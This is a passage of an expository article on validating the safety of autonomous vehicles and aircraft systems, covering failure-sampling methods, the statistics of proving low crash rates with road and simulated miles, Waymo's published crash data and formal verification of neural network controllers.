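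| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10^-5 | 28 | 22 | 9 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 54 | 26 | 18 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 × 10^-5 | 74 | 113 | 9 |

One would expect only one to three failures in 50,000 plain samples. To match the new method's 6 per cent error on the pendulum, plain sampling would need roughly nine million samples. The "true" values used to measure that error come from ten million plain samples, which produced only about 200 failures for the pendulum. The pendulum's "true" value is therefore uncertain by around 7 per cent, and the new method's actual error could be somewhat more or less than 6 per cent.

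Feng and colleagues applied a related idea to real vehicles in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Almost every moment of ordinary traffic is uneventful and useless for training an adversary, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The trained adversaries controlled simulated traffic around a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks. This sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and weighting the results kept the estimates unbiased.

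### Splitting a busy scene into pairs

For small problems, a computer can calculate $v(s)$ without a neural network by working backwards from the final states. $v(s)$ is 1 in a collision and 0 where a run ends safely. In every other state, it is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Larger problems have too many states for this method. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives each car 900 possible states, partly by dividing its position and speed into 15 values each. Two cars then have 810,000 combined states, and five cars have about 6 × 10^14.

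The test scene was a car turning left onto a road with four other cars. Scene decomposition splits this into four small problems, each containing the turning car and one of the others. The researchers then trained a neural network on simulations of the full scene to set the weight of each problem's solution in each state, and to add its own estimate where none of the solutions fitted. The resulting search produced collisions in 22 per cent of its runs, compared with 0.27 per cent for the cross-entropy method and 0.11 per cent for plain sampling. In a scene with only one other car, the backward calculation alone produced collisions in 17 per cent of runs, compared with 0.8 per cent for plain sampling.

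In one of the collisions the search found, an approaching car switched on its turn signal but drove straight on, and the turning car pulled out in front of it. The method suits failures like this one, which involve only two cars. If one car hides another, or if braking for one puts the turning car in the path of another, the danger depends on all three cars and doesn't appear when each pair is considered separately. The network can correct for this only if such events occur in its training runs. The researchers also allowed only one car to receive a disturbance at each step. This reduced the choices from 7^4 = 2,401 to 28, but it ruled out any failure that requires two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment. They measured how many collisions the search found and left estimating the total failure probability for later work.

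The survey by Corso and colleagues also covers another kind of decomposition, which separates a car's image recognition from its other functions. Engineers first simulate the car with a detector that is always right, and then with one that performs as badly as possible. If the car is safe in a scenario with both, the detector's errors don't matter there. The engineers then search for misleading images only in scenarios where the car is safe with the first detector but collides with the second. This avoids searching all possible images for every scenario, but requires some knowledge of how the car is built.

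### Bayesian safety validation

When each test requires a lot of computation but has only a few parameters, engineers can build a model that predicts the results with much less computation. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) did this for a neural network that detects runways in camera images. They varied two parameters, the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway, and counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

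The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested points and states how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the algorithm chooses three new points:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain, in order to discover unknown failures;
- one near the predicted border between success and failure, in order to locate that border more precisely;
- one inside the predicted failure region, drawn according to how likely the conditions are in operation.

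It runs the real detector on these points, updates the model, and repeats. At the end, it estimates the failure probability by applying the model to a grid of 500 × 500 points, which takes very little computation compared with generating and testing 250,000 images.

After 333 rounds and 999 images, the researchers had found 571 failures, whereas plain sampling would have found about six. They estimated the failure probability at 0.58 per cent, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 images. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 images to estimate it with a typical error of 10 per cent. The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the researchers also tested the method on three artificial problems with known answers, where the errors were below 1 per cent after 999 evaluations.

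These problems all have only two parameters. A grid with 500 values for each of ten parameters would have about 10^27 points, so a problem with many parameters would need a different way of calculating the final estimate. Fitting a Gaussian process also becomes slow with many tests, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of tests.

### When the search misses a failure mode

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the proposal can produce every failure that can happen. Suppose a system has two failure regions, A with probability 10^-6 and B with probability 10^-5, and the proposal covers only A. If half of 10,000 runs land in A, each with a weight of about 2 × 10^-6, the estimate is 10^-6 with a standard error of about 1 per cent. The true failure probability is 1.1 × 10^-5, eleven times as high. More runs would reduce the standard error, but the estimate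 would stay near 10^-6.

Corso and colleagues note that very large weights are a sign of a poor proposal, but that sign is missing here because no run reaches B, which leaves all the weights similar.

Engineers can partly protect themselves by mixing in plain sampling. If they draw a tenth of the 10,000 runs from the real distribution, the proposal covers B, and the estimate is correct on average. But the chance that any of those 1,000 runs lands in B is only 1 per cent. Otherwise, the estimate stays about eleven times too low. If one run lands in B, the engineers learn that B exists, but the run's weight of about 10 raises the estimate to roughly 10^-3, about 90 times too high.

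In a pendulum experiment by Delecki and colleagues, the pendulum could fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54 per cent too low on average, as one would expect after missing one of two similar failure modes. They varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, compared with 99 for plain sampling, so judging the methods by consistency would have favoured the one that missed a failure mode.

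The number of failures found can be just as misleading. Moss and colleagues tested the three parts of their method separately on an artificial problem with two failure regions, using 90 evaluations each time:

| Points chosen | Share of tests that failed (%) | Error of the estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain only | 4 | 4.4 |
| Near the border only | 41 | 93.7 |
| Inside predicted failure regions only | 71 | 21.7 |
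| All three | 30 | 3.6 |

The search that found the most failures gave a poor estimate, while exploring uncertain areas gave a good one despite finding few failures. Engineers therefore need to set aside some tests for areas where they expect no failures. This is feasible with two parameters, but with hundreds of disturbances the unexplored areas are far too large to cover. Not finding a second failure mode is then only weak evidence that none exists.

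### Generative models and language models

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two separate failure modes well. Diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators, can represent much more complicated distributions. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses one to generate whole runs of a robotic system, training it repeatedly on runs that come closer and closer to failure. This method covered more failure modes than earlier black-box methods and needed fewer simulations, but it can still miss a mode that never appears in its training runs. To estimate a failure probability from its output, engineers also need the value of $q(\mathbf{x})$ for each run, which is harder to calculate for a diffusion model than for a normal distribution.

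Language models can suggest situations in words and turn them into simulations. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) uses a language model to describe dangerous traffic situations, split each description into details such as the road layout and each vehicle's behaviour, and match these details with simulator code. The resulting scenarios caused 15 per cent more collisions than those of earlier methods. In *LLM-Attacker* (Mei and colleagues, 2025), several language models choose which road user should endanger the car being tested, and a conventional optimisation algorithm then calculates that road user's path.

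This approach can find cases that the other algorithms in this section cannot. For example, a language model might generate a case with a figure painted on the back of a van, which the crossing's ten parameters leave out, and engineers could then add it to the simulation. But the model does not provide a reliable probability for the case. Until someone measures how often cars meet such vans, engineers can use the case to show that the car has a fault, but they cannot include it in their estimate of how often the car will fail.

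## How much testing shows that failures are rare enough?

A search algorithm may find a car's failures within a few thousand simulated runs. Before release, the manufacturer also has to show that failures will be rare in ordinary use. The longer a test runs without a failure, the stronger the evidence that failures are rare.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a car has the same probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a given rate $p$, engineers drive until a clean record at that rate would have a probability of at most 5 per cent:

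$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that the failure rate is below $p$ takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ runs without a failure. This is about $3/p$ for small $p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a car with a failure rate of $p$ or higher would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the car is safe.

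*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show a lower injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

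The test also rejects many good cars. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and pass only 5 per cent of the time. A fleet ten times as safe would pass about 74 per cent of the time. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to support the same claim.

Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than ruling out a high one. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with 100 cars. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car's death rate is low enough.

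### Much lower failure rates

Critical aircraft systems have stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. The zero-failure rule requires testing for three times as long. Butler and Finelli added that such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

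Reliability-growth models seemed to avoid the need for such long tests. Engineers test a program until it fails, correct the fault, and continue testing. As they remove faults, failures become rarer, and the model extends this trend to predict the failure rate of the latest version. If the prediction is accurate, engineers don't have to test that version for thousands of years.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs per second would need a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ to meet the target. If the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would reach this after removing 23 faults. But the last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000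 years of real-time testing. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. With the model, the engineers can avoid testing the final version, but they first have to find the faults whose removal would make it good enough, and the last of these cause failures almost as rare as the ones they hope to rule out.

### Using what engineers already know

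The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers learned before the test by analysing the design, testing the brakes and running simulations. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Engineers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But few engineers could justify a complete prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior they chose.

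*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of prior beliefs. In its example, engineers are 90 per cent confident that a car's rate of fatal crashes is at most a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a test without deaths, that prior puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at the engineers' goal and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from a good one.

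The engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. If $p$ is the human death rate per mile and $\varepsilon$ is the target rate, $n$ miles without a death multiply the odds by about $e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$. The test therefore needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

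With 90 per cent initial confidence, the same formula gives 69 million miles if no death occurs and about 1.6 billion if one does. The engineers said only that the car probably meets its goal, so after a death the least favourable prior is one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death per $10^{15}$ miles. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

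The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the original goal, however far the car drives, because the engineers stated nothing about lower rates. The reduction in testing depends entirely on their initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the verification of simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and on how often similar systems later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Few new designs have a history that would justify 90 per cent confidence that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, so counting an old version's miles towards a new one requires further assumptions.

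### What the largest fleets can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their study, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers on similar streets in the same five metropolitan areas:

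| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate is adjusted upward because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. The claim about injuries is therefore well supported for these cities and streets. It does not extend to freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven few miles on them, or to snow, which is rare in the five areas.

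The last row of the table represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Over the whole fleet, this difference is far too large to be chance. The results for single cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crash in 8.6 million miles, but the zero-failure rule excludes only rates above 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate there of 0.22. Human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of the same record over that distance. Waymo also had no such crash in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, where human drivers would have had about ten.

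*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached similar conclusions from older data, covering 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Until a US rule change in June 2025 brought the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports, companies had to report even trivial contacts. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75 per cent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

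Part of that difference is because nobody was inside the Waymo in almost half of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which do not depend on whether anyone is on board, show a similar reduction. The IIHS study included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to support a conclusion either way. The confidence interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to 269 per cent above it.

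The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS data, while human drivers in the same areas had 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and a one-in-three chance of having none. Over Waymo's full 271 million miles, they would have about six. If Waymo's three most serious crashes had all been fatal, a fleet with the human rate would still have a 15 per cent chance of having three or fewer. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate claim about deaths. At its reported pace of just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take about 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

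To supplement its mileage, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The original crashes were all between human drivers, so they leave out any that only a driverless car would cause.

With so few deaths, one event can change the result, so researchers have to decide beforehand what to count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published rates include crashes regardless of fault, which avoids disputes about blame but includes some crashes that have nothing to do with how well the car drives.

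Crash rates can also miss violations of the specification that happen not to hurt anyone. The US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 because Waymo's cars had continued to pass stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of these incidents happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix. The company said it had received no citations since March 2026. Its crash figures combine all its software versions, so they wouldn't readily show whether one version behaves worse than the others.

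Other companies publish less. According to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, Baidu's robotaxis had driven more than 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) autonomously by the end of October 2026. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said they were about ten times as safe as human drivers. The report gives no crash counts or human crash rate, so readers cannot check the claim. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for the others.

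### The probability of failure per scenario

Most miles are uneventful, so manufacturers prefer to test chosen scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask what such tests reveal about safety in use. They define the probability of failure per scenario as

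$$\theta = \int_D \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\,Op(x)\,dx.$$

Here $D$ contains all concrete scenarios in the operational design domain, and $Op$ is the operational profile, the probability distribution over the situations the car meets in use. If engineers divide the domain into logical scenarios, the integral becomes a sum, $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\,Op_i$, with each logical scenario's failure probability weighted by how often that scenario occurs.

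Suppose that 90 per cent of scenarios involve following other traffic, with one failure in 10 million. Another 9.9 per cent are ordinary crossings, with one failure in a million. In the last 0.1 per cent, a child runs into the road, and the car fails once in 1,000. The total is about 1.2 failures per million scenarios, and 84 per cent of them involve a child. If children run into the road five times as often as the engineers assumed, the total rises to 5.2 per million, even though the car's failure rate in each kind of scenario is unchanged. Engineers can test dangerous cases more often than they occur and correct for this by importance sampling, but they still need the operational profile, which is how often each kind of scenario occurs in use. This profile is difficult to estimate and changes with new roads and roadworks.

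Without such an estimate, engineers have no principled rule for when to stop testing. Many use coverage, the share of listed scenarios they have tested. If they divide the domain into 10,000 logical scenarios and run one hand-picked case in each, coverage is 100 per cent, whether the untested cases are harmless or deadly. As with tests of every pair of values, the figure also depends on how finely they divide distances and speeds. If they instead drew 10,000 cases at random from the operational profile and saw no failure, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that $\theta$ is below 3 in 10,000.

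Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the remaining risk that assessors will accept should determine when testing stops. But testing randomly drawn scenarios saves effort only if testers use importance sampling or can justify excluding harmless scenarios. Otherwise, if a car meets ten scenarios per mile, ruling out a death rate as high as human drivers' takes 2.75 billion scenarios without a death, which is equivalent to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

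### When miles find more faults, and when scenarios do

Tests also find faults that engineers can correct, but the number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. In large IBM systems, over 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Correcting a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while correcting a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Driving ordinary miles tends to reveal the frequent faults, while a search for unusual scenarios may use all its tests on the rare ones. Rare faults still matter in a large fleet, because with 3,000 cars in constant operation, a 5,000-year fault would appear about every 20 months.

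Zhao and colleagues compared driving by the mile with testing chosen scenarios, for a car with a single fault that causes a failure in an ordinary scenario with probability $q$. They assumed that engineers fix the fault completely once they see it. They modeled driving by the mile as a series of randomly drawn scenarios. After $t$ of these, the expected probability of failure is $q(1-q)^t$. Chosen scenarios do better if each is more likely than an ordinary scenario to reveal the fault.

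For a fault confined to one logical scenario, the result depends on how common that scenario is. Suppose engineers have 10,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, and the car fails in 2 per cent of cases in one of them. In scenario-based testing, each logical scenario gets 100 tests. These are the chances of finding the fault:

| Share of the faulty scenario in ordinary use | Equal tests per scenario | Random draws from ordinary use |
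|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | 18% |
| 1% | 87% | 86% |
| 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

With 100 logical scenarios, the two approaches break even at a share of 1 per cent. Scenario-based testing is better for rarer situations, because it tests them more often than road driving would, and worse for common ones, because most of its tests cover other situations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. Engineers don't know in advance whether a fault lies in a rare or a common situation, which is a reason to use both. A good search algorithm can make scenario-based testing more competitive by choosing cases within each scenario that are more likely to fail.

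### Whether simulated results count

Simulation could supply the huge number of tests that physical testing cannot. A million simulated copies of Butler and Finelli's aircraft system, running in real time, would accumulate $10^{10}$ hours in about 14 months. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, which exceeds the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock called for on real roads. But these miles are evidence about real traffic only if cars fail about as often in the simulator as on the road.

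Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by estimating the probability of failure from real scenarios and from comparable simulated ones, then calculating how confident engineers can be that the two probabilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In their worked example, "failure" means a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95 per cent. The car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. The confidence is only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails the check. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the confidence to 91 per cent. More tests reduce random error but cannot correct a simulator that produces too few near misses, so the engineers improve the simulator. Its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 per cent, and it just passes.

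The engineers in the example then simulate 50,000 scenarios and estimate the near-miss rate at 2.83 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98 per cent. That interval applies only to the simulator. The check allowed a difference of 2 percentage points from the real tests, so the real rate could be far outside the interval. The failures can also differ even when the rates are similar, for instance if the simulated car brakes late for pedestrians while the real one overlooks cyclists.

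The check hardly works for deaths. Five hundred real scenarios would almost certainly include none, so a simulator in which nobody ever dies would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues would therefore combine such comparisons with evidence about how well engineers built the simulator and its physical models. They also point out that leaving out a real hazard is a more serious error than simulating crashes that would never happen on the road, because engineers may then release a dangerous car rather than just waste time.

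## How far can mathematical proof replace testing?

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as the braking formula $v^2/2b$ does for every speed. That formula is one line long, but the neural networks that recognise pedestrians can have millions of numerical weights.

ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, was one of the first realistic systems that researchers tried to verify by proof. An early prototype consists of 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and outputs advice for one of them to turn or stay on course. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Testing 100 values for each of the five numbers would take 10 billion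 runs and could still miss a failure between the tested values, whereas the proof covers those values too.

### Two cases for every unit

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit in ACAS Xu multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds them up. If the sum $z$ is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Once the case for each unit is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly determine whether any input in the region violates the specification. But different inputs put the units into different cases, and $r$ units allow up to $2^r$ combinations of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Before *Reluplex*, specialised tools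 could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time as they grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

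This result concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular network may be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks made by turning 100 random logical formulas, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each, into ReLU networks. Making such a network fail is equivalent to finding values that make the formula true, a classic NP-complete problem. The largest formulas have about 10^30 possible combinations of values, yet four verification programs answered all 100 correctly, with about 100 seconds for each.

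Many units in ACAS Xu never need to be split into two cases. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, at first lets a unit's output break the ReLU rule, then repairs these violations one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. Even so, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

### Branch and bound

Most of today's leading verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases until each can be settled. To avoid splitting every unit, the verifier first calculates with a simplified version of the network. Suppose a unit's input can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The graph of its output is a line that bends at zero, which the verifier replaces with the triangle that encloses it. An input of 0 can then produce any output from 0 to 0.5, although the real unit would output exactly 0. The simplified network therefore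 allows every output the real one can produce, along with some extra ones.

The verifier then works through these steps:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the safety margin, using the triangles.
2. If the bound is zero or higher, the specification holds in this case.
3. If the bound is negative, run the real network on the input that produced it. If the network fails, the verifier has found a counterexample and stops.
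4. Otherwise, pick a unit and split the case in two, one with a negative input to that unit and one with an input of zero or more. Repeat the steps for both.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to reuse such work for a later version of a network, gives an example with four ReLU units. The two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must never fall below −14, so the safety margin is the output plus 14. The verifier's first lower bound on this margin is −7, but the corresponding input does not make the real network fail. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases on one unit, and keeps splitting the cases whose bound is still negative on other units. After four splits, all five remaining cases have a bound of at least zero, which completes the proof. The verifier has calculated nine bounds, one at the start and two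 after each split. Splitting on all four units in every case would have produced $2^4 = 16$ cases.

This saves little work with four units, but it can save an enormous amount with 300. A proof that needs 10,000 splits requires computing 20,001 bounds, instead of checking up to 10^90 cases. A proof may need more than 10,000 splits, and the number depends heavily on which units the verifier picks. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, the verifier can also split the range of an input, for example by treating near and far aircraft separately.

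### What the best verifiers achieve

In the 2026 competition, each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller cases, settled 46 per cent.

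These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

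The ACAS Xu tasks that once took up to several days now have a limit of 116 seconds each, and three programs solved all of them. For the other networks, size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was not difficult, while 77 tasks on tiny vision transformers remained unsolved. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and on how far the property lets the input vary. A wider range leaves more units with two possible cases.

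The winner's overall success rate of 94 per cent also depends on which tasks the organisers included. Almost a third of the tasks concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner settled all of those. Its success rate on the other tasks is 91 per cent.

Most of the image tasks concern robustness around a single picture. In the vision transformer tasks, for example, the network's answer must stay the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so even if each can only stay the same or move one level up or down, there are more than 10^1465 variants, too many to test. But to a person, all these variants look like the same picture, and the proof doesn't apply to a photograph taken a second later.

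Counterexamples are also useful because each one is a real fault in the network. The three traffic sign networks recognise between 82 and 96 per cent of German test signs, but the winner found small changes that altered the network's answer in 36 of 45 tasks. No program proved a network robust in any of the other nine.

Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. One network for classifying small photographs was trained to withstand changes to each pixel of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It classified 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66 per cent. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

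Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but checking the answer "proved" is much harder. ACT, a program from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, compared with 123 for the competition's winner. This could be an advance, but the competition cannot confirm it because the designers of these tasks had removed most pictures with known counterexamples. A faulty program that always answered "proved" could also have scored 200. On other tasks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check.

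### From the network to the whole vehicle

A proof about a network's advice does not show that two aircraft will stay apart, because their separation also depends on how they move after receiving it. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues therefore consider verifying a controller in isolation inadequate when the specification concerns the whole system (*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, 2024).

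Reachability analysis accounts for how the system moves. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates every state the system could be in a moment later, and repeats this step by step. If none of these states is forbidden, the system is safe for the period examined.

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a typical task from a separate competition for whole systems. A neural network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car drives at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The verifier must show that the distance stays above a safe minimum, initially about 52 metres, for the next five seconds. The network chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second, so the analysis covers 50 decisions.

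Exact sets of states quickly become too complicated to compute, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large. The excess carries over to the next step. If each step made the set 5 per cent too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than eleven times its true width. It might then overlap with forbidden states that the car could never reach, and the verifier could not prove that the car is safe. Splitting the starting set into smaller ones gives tighter results but takes more computation.

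Proof also has a theoretical limit. A car that switches between driving, braking and standing still is a hybrid system, which combines continuous movement with sudden changes of mode. For hybrid systems in general, reachability is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system. This is because hybrid systems can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Verifiers can still prove that many individual systems are safe, but sometimes they will reach no conclusion. According to Elimelech and colleagues, this restricts reachability analysis to relatively simple systems or systems under specific constraints.

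Another approach divides the possible states into a grid and calculates for each cell whether the system can reach a forbidden state from there. The pedestrian crossing requires six dimensions: the car's position and speed along the road, and the pedestrian's position and velocity in each of two directions. With 100 points in each dimension, the grid has 10^12 cells, and storing one eight-byte number per cell takes 8 terabytes. A second pedestrian adds four dimensions and raises the number of cells to 10^20.

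### Stating what a camera should detect

A proof also needs a precise specification. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write the rule for avoiding an obstacle as

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \mathrm{dist}(\mathit{vehicle}, \mathit{obstacle}) \ge d_{\min},$$

where the square means "at all times". The formula takes the obstacle's position as given, but a driverless car has to work it out from camera images and other sensor data.

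To prove that a car's network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one, engineers would need a formula that determines from the pixel values whether a pedestrian is there. Nobody has such a formula, which would have to cover people wearing costumes, pushing prams or standing half hidden behind vans. If engineers had one, they could use it as the detector, but they train neural networks on examples because they cannot write the rule down.

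The competition tasks therefore use substitutes. In one set, a small object detector has to keep recognising the same object when the pixels change slightly. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 tasks, but the property does not cover pedestrians whom the detector misses in the original image. Another set concerns camera movements, and the winner proved the property in 93 of 100 cases. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

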